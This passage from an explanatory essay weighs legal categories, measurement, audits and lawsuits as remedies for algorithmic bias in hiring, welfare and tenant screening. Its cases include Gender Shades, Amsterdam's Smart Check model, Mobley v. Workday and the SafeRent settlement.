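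The size of a disparity may still matter in hiring. Every case had already passed a significance test with only 20 characters per group, so participants saw few small differences to compare with the large ones. Also, when several people judged the same pair, they chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The public also overlooks some harms. In one situation, female characters were more likely than male characters to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it realistic. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend using such rankings to guide an investigation, not to decide whether a disparity is harmful.

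Their study also illustrates how small harms could accumulate. An agent that assumed a Native American user preferred informal contact might telephone a clinic instead of booking online, and text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. Each choice is harmless by itself, but together they would leave the user with fewer records for a dispute. Nobody would sue over one such choice, and an audit of hiring tools would not examine it.

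### Wider categories, new measures or limits on use

Legislators could begin by widening the legal categories. New York City did this in 2016, when it banned job discrimination against many people who care for children or disabled relatives. But the city's bias audits still cover only sex and race, so a carer there may have a right but lack the evidence to enforce it. Wachter's theory would protect groups that no legislator has thought of, but judges would have to decide which criteria are justified. Citron and Solove want courts to recognise more privacy harms, including damage to a person's autonomy, reputation and relationships. Changes like these could eventually get the bookkeeper some compensation, though she would still have to discover what the tool had done and prove that it harmed her.

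New measures would help people discover these harms, and some would take little work. The vendor could calculate an impact ratio for career breaks from the applications it already holds. A regulator with records from several employers could compare the number of people all of them rejected with the number expected by chance, as Bommasani and colleagues did.

An auditor could compare an unlimited number of groups. If the auditor tests 200 of them at the usual 5% significance level and the tool treats them all alike, about ten will appear, by chance, to suffer discrimination. Demanding stronger evidence reduces the false alarms but makes real disadvantages to small groups harder to detect. Somebody has to choose what to test, and complaints from rejected applicants are probably a better guide than a search through every possible group. Measuring a harm also does not oblige anyone to stop it,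 as is true of the impacts in an impact assessment.

A legislature can instead limit how organisations use software, without requiring proof that anyone suffered. The EU's AI Act already bans most systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace. Citron and Solove argue similarly that plaintiffs should not always have to prove harm when a lawsuit serves to deter misconduct rather than compensate a victim. *TransUnion* limits such private suits in federal court, but regulators can still enforce the rules, though they only have the resources for a handful of cases a year.

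Limits on use can also be too blunt. A ban on employment dates would hide the bookkeeper's two-year gap but also her twelve years of experience. A better rule would forbid tools from lowering a score because of a career break unless the employer had evidence that people with breaks did the job worse. The university laboratory could test for a penalty with paired applications, and a regulator could act on the result without working out who would otherwise have got the job.

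Such a rule is the most promising of these remedies for people like the bookkeeper, because it avoids the questions of standing, loss and causation on which her own claim would probably fail. It would work only for criteria already identified as suspect, so regulators would still need new measures to find the others. It would also come too late for the bookkeeper herself, who would need a wider legal category to recover anything for her lost chance at the job.

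## Whether audits and lawsuits change what organisations do

A vendor that learns its tool scores applicants lower for career breaks can retrain it, withdraw it or keep selling it. Continuing to sell it is common, as most auditors in the 2022 survey had found. The best-known audits may give too hopeful an impression, because an audit that changes nothing is less likely to become well known.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

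In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three face-classifying programs for Gender Shades, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. Because light-skinned men dominated the usual collections of test photographs, the researchers assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 45% of the faces were women's, and 46% had darker skin.

IBM, Microsoft and Megvii received the audit results in December 2017, in a form that named none of them. The names were published in February 2018. Security researchers similarly tell software companies about flaws before publishing them. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the results, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

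Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added programs from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each program got a person's gender wrong.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
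| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% | Not tested | 6.6% |

The audit probably caused much of the improvement. All three named companies improved within months, and improved most for the group the audit had shown to be worst served. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the study when they announced their updates. According to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, Buolamwini said the improvements disproved the idea that the problem was mainly physics.

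The comparison with Amazon and Kairos provides limited evidence about whether being named made companies improve, because nobody had run the same test on those two in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 50% that year, Amazon improved slightly more than IBM did, without being named. If the rate was 31%, Amazon did not improve at all. The researchers also chose which companies to audit partly for their market share, so the named companies might have improved at a different rate from the others even without the audit.

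A company can also make its own results look better than an outsider's. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the faces its program classified with at least 99% confidence, which left out many of the hard cases.

The improvements may have been narrow, too. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, a task on which outsiders had publicly audited both companies. The paper suggests that audits may encourage companies to fix only what the auditors test. The hiring vendor could likewise respond to an audit of career breaks by removing the penalty for them while leaving in place a penalty for part-time work.

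In June 2020, during widespread protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its program for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police without a federal law. Campaigners and politicians had cited the Gender Shades audit when they called for limits, but the companies did not act until the protests, more than two years after the audit. The audit may have influenced their decisions, but nobody can say how much.

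Other companies have dropped a faulty feature. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter stopped automatically cropping most image previews after outside researchers and its own staff found that the software favoured white faces. Twitter could show the whole picture instead, but an employer with 2,000 applicants for one job would find it much harder to give up its ranking tool.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

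Amsterdam tested its Smart Check system for bias and abandoned it before putting it into general use. The system was meant to help the city decide which applications for social assistance to investigate. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* lists addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims among the data the system used. According to the municipality's entry in the official Dutch register of algorithms, the model used 15 data points to label an application "research-worthy" or not, and a member of staff then checked the label.

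The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so that staff can see what raised a score. None of the 15 data points was a sensitive characteristic. The first version was still biased against migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. A model can develop this bias without data on nationality or sex, because other facts about people are correlated with both.

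The city tried to correct this by *reweighting* its historical data, which means making some past cases count for more than others in training. Suppose the records contain 100 migrants, of whom investigators marked 60 as suspicious, and 100 Dutch nationals, of whom they marked 40. A standard method gives each case the weight

(share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

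The weight is (0.5 × 0.5)/0.3, or about 0.83, for a suspicious migrant and (0.5 × 0.5)/0.2, or 1.25, for a suspicious Dutch national. After weighting, both groups have 50 suspicious cases, so the model no longer learns from the data that migrants are more suspicious.

Amsterdam also asked for advice. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits a citizens' council on work and income with valuable input on the design, but some advisers objected to the whole idea. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had been informally advising the city for almost two years, was astonished when he heard in February 2023 that it planned to assess every application with an algorithm.

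From April to July 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. The city then scrapped the model because of the bias and doubts about whether the model was proportionate, according to Fast Feed's *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

The reversal shows why a test on old records isn't enough. Reweighting balances the cases in the training data, but new applicants may differ from past ones. Chance could also explain some of the reversal, since a pilot of a few months includes far fewer people than years of records. Either way, the city had no good evidence that its correction worked. Its decision protected applicants from a faulty model but returned them to the previous human judgement, which may have its own biases.

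### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam had a strong reason to be careful. The Dutch newspaper Trouw notes that the national government had already harmed innocent people by using biased algorithms to combat benefit fraud. In the childcare benefits scandal, the national tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay years of benefits. It chose whom to check using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

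The harm continued for years. Parents could go to court, but until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld a rule that made families repay everything over small errors. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government offered victims at least €30,000 each, but by then some had lost their homes or jobs.

The software was only part of the cause, since the repayment rule would have ruined families however officials had selected them. Amsterdam looked for people it had wrongly flagged while it could still easily stop, whereas the tax authority dismissed the best evidence of its mistakes by treating parents' complaints as the protests of fraudsters. But the two programmes were very different, so the contrast cannot show that Amsterdam's tests prevented a similar disaster.

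### What New York employers did

New York City's audit law also gave some employers a reason to reconsider their tools. One employer in the *Null Compliance* study had stopped using them for jobs in the city. That could be a success for the law if the employer stopped because it had found bias. But it may only have wanted to avoid the cost of an audit or the risk of publishing one, and it could have kept using the same tool for jobs elsewhere.

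Dropping a tool can even widen disparities. For example, a tool might advance 30% of men and 24% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. If the recruiters who replace it advance 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio falls to 0.67. The law would no longer require an audit, so nobody would publish the lower figure.

Many employers said the law did not apply to them. Some may have reclassified their tools, either by changing how much weight a score carried or by describing the same process differently. Only the first change could affect applicants. The city has checked too few employers to show which change they made. To find out, a researcher would need each employer's selection rates from before and after the law.

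### Mobley v. Workday

In a major American lawsuit over hiring software, Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Employers use Workday's products to receive and sort applications, and Mobley sued the company rather than the employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

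Workday argued that a software vendor is not an employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) explains that federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent". Under the order, an employer can make a vendor its agent by handing over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses software or people to do the work.

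Lin tested Workday's position by imagining a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing that it does so. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But Lin rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that the company finds workers for employers.

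The ruling on agents matters to people like the bookkeeper because it weakens the excuse that too many parties were involved to hold any one of them responsible. However, Lin ruled at a stage when a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 reports that she also rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate. The case now rests on disparate impact.

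In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Derek Mobley invite other people to join his age discrimination claim against Workday. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were denied employment recommendations. The order required little evidence, and its only direct effect was to let the court notify these applicants about the case. More than 15,000 people joined.

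A June 2026 ruling came closer to the bookkeeper's problem. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software uses signs of disability, including gaps in employment history, to flag applicants. The claim could help someone who stopped work because of an illness. The same statute also protects people from discrimination over a relative's known disability, but a tool that has only the two-year gap as data has no record that the bookkeeper was caring for a parent.

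On November 10, 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. If she breaks up the group, its members would have to sue individually, as Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's main arguments:

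- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them at all.
- Each employer decides whether to switch the features on and whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it.

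The third argument is weaker than it looks. In 2024 people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software, and employers made more than 27 million offers, so about 92% of applications led to no offer. Most plaintiffs would have a long list of rejections from both kinds of employer even if the features were badly biased. Comparing the rates at which older and younger applicants advanced would be much more informative.

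The fourth argument raises a more serious difficulty, because an age claim needs data on age, which New York's bias audits would not supply either. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and nobody has received compensation from the case.

### The SafeRent settlement

A lawsuit over housing has gone further. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in spring 2021. The management company rejected her because of a score from SafeRent, which screens tenants for landlords. She sent references showing she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years, but the company replied that it did not accept appeals, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

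Louis and others sued SafeRent in May 2022, alleging that its score ignored vouchers, although public authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. They also objected to its use of credit history, because Black and Hispanic Americans have lower median credit scores. SafeRent replied, much as Workday has, that it did not make the final decision. Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs' law firm, reports on its page *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* that Judge Angel Kelley let the federal housing claims proceed in July 2023.

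The parties then settled. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent would pay up to $2.275 million. Up to $1.1 million of this was for the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the other $1.175 million was for tenants who made valid claims, the cost of running the settlement, and awards of up to $10,000 each to Louis and the other lead plaintiff, Monica Douglas.

SafeRent also agreed to change its reports for five years:

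- If a landlord uses the "affordable" version of the score, the report will contain no tenant score and no advice to accept or decline the applicant.
- If a landlord uses another version, the same applies unless the landlord certifies that the applicant is not using a voucher.
- Before SafeRent uses a new tenant score in these reports, an outside organisation must find it valid for voucher holders.

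The last term amounts to a compulsory audit, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have a say in who conducts it. But SafeRent may still pass on another company's ordinary credit score, so a landlord can reject a voucher holder over the credit history the plaintiffs complained about, although SafeRent will no longer recommend doing so.

Kelley approved the settlement on November 20, 2024 and kept the power to enforce it for five years after SafeRent makes the changes. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. The settlement covers two groups whom Massachusetts landlords turned down because of their SafeRent scores: everyone with a publicly funded voucher, and Black and Hispanic people with such vouchers. The first group could sue regardless of race because Massachusetts bans housing discrimination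 against people who receive rental assistance. The settlement does not cover Black applicants without vouchers.

Louis eventually found a flat that cost $200 more in a less desirable area. If the difference was $200 a month, the extra rent over three and a half years would come to about $8,400. That is most of the $10,000 award she could receive, which was not available to other tenants.

### Speed, beneficiaries and compensation

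The audits produced changes sooner than the lawsuits did, but only one of the lawsuits has paid people who had already been harmed.

| Case | Time to a remedy | Who benefits | Help for people already harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | 66 to 190 days after the companies got the results | Anyone whose face the new versions classify | None |
| Amsterdam | The city dropped the model after a pilot of a few months | Future welfare applicants | Staff checked the model's labels during the pilot |
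| SafeRent | 30 months from lawsuit to final approval | Future applicants with vouchers | Payments to those with valid claims |
| Workday | None after almost four years | Nobody so far | None so far |

Audits lead to quick changes when an organisation wants to act or fears embarrassment. IBM lowered its error rate after an audit, without waiting for a judge to decide whether misclassifying a woman's face was a legal injury. But it could have ignored the results, and nothing obliged it to keep the new error rate low. SafeRent, by contrast, has promised a court to keep to its new practices for five years, and the plaintiffs can go back to the judge if it does not.

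Audits and lawsuits also address different harms. Gender Shades exposed a quality-of-service harm that few of the people affected could have sued over. The lawsuits concern lost homes and jobs, and they can help only people who can link their loss to a legally protected characteristic. Regulators' cases, such as the FTC's against Rite Aid, may not compensate anyone.

Audits could make lawsuits more effective. If the law required employers to record age and test for age bias, Mobley's expert would have had data to analyse. Lawsuits could also make companies take audits more seriously, since a vendor that ignored a bad result would have to explain why to a judge. The bookkeeper would still need a lawsuit to be compensated for her last application, though an audit might remove the penalty before she applies again.

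### How to measure the effect of an audit mandate

None of these cases shows how much an audit mandate would change the average company. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is a better model because it assigned factories to the new system at random. A state introducing compulsory audits of hiring tools could do something similar by requiring a random half of large employers to comply in the first year and the rest two years later.

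Researchers would measure how employers treated applicants, not how many audits they published. They could send paired applications to both halves before the law took effect and again a year later. If G is the gap between the two kinds of applicant in the share who advance, the effect of the mandate is

(G after − G before, audited employers) − (G after − G before, other employers)

If the gap falls from 6 to 3 percentage points among audited employers and from 6 to 5 among the others, the mandate caused 2 points of the 3-point fall. The other point would probably have disappeared anyway. Raji and Buolamwini could not make this calculation because they had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos.

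Detecting an effect of that size would be expensive. If employers treated the two applicants differently in 20% of pairs, researchers would need about 16,000 pairs in each half and each year to have an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 125,000 applications, 50% more than Kline and colleagues sent in their experiment. Researchers would need even more if results varied a lot between employers. Records of real applicants would be cheaper if the state could require employers to supply them.

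The researchers should keep employers that drop their tools in the analysis, since the law may lead some employers to replace software with biased recruiters. They should also send some applications that differ in ways the required audit does not examine, such as a career break. If the gap between men and women shrank but the penalty for career breaks stayed the same, the mandate would have had the narrow effect that *Saving Face* warned about.

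Shared vendors are the hardest problem, because a vendor that improves its tool for audited employers may give its other customers the same update. The comparison would then understate the law's effect. The state could avoid this by randomly choosing vendors instead of employers and auditing all of a chosen vendor's customers first. But a few large vendors may dominate the market, and with only ten of them, one unusual vendor could determine the result.
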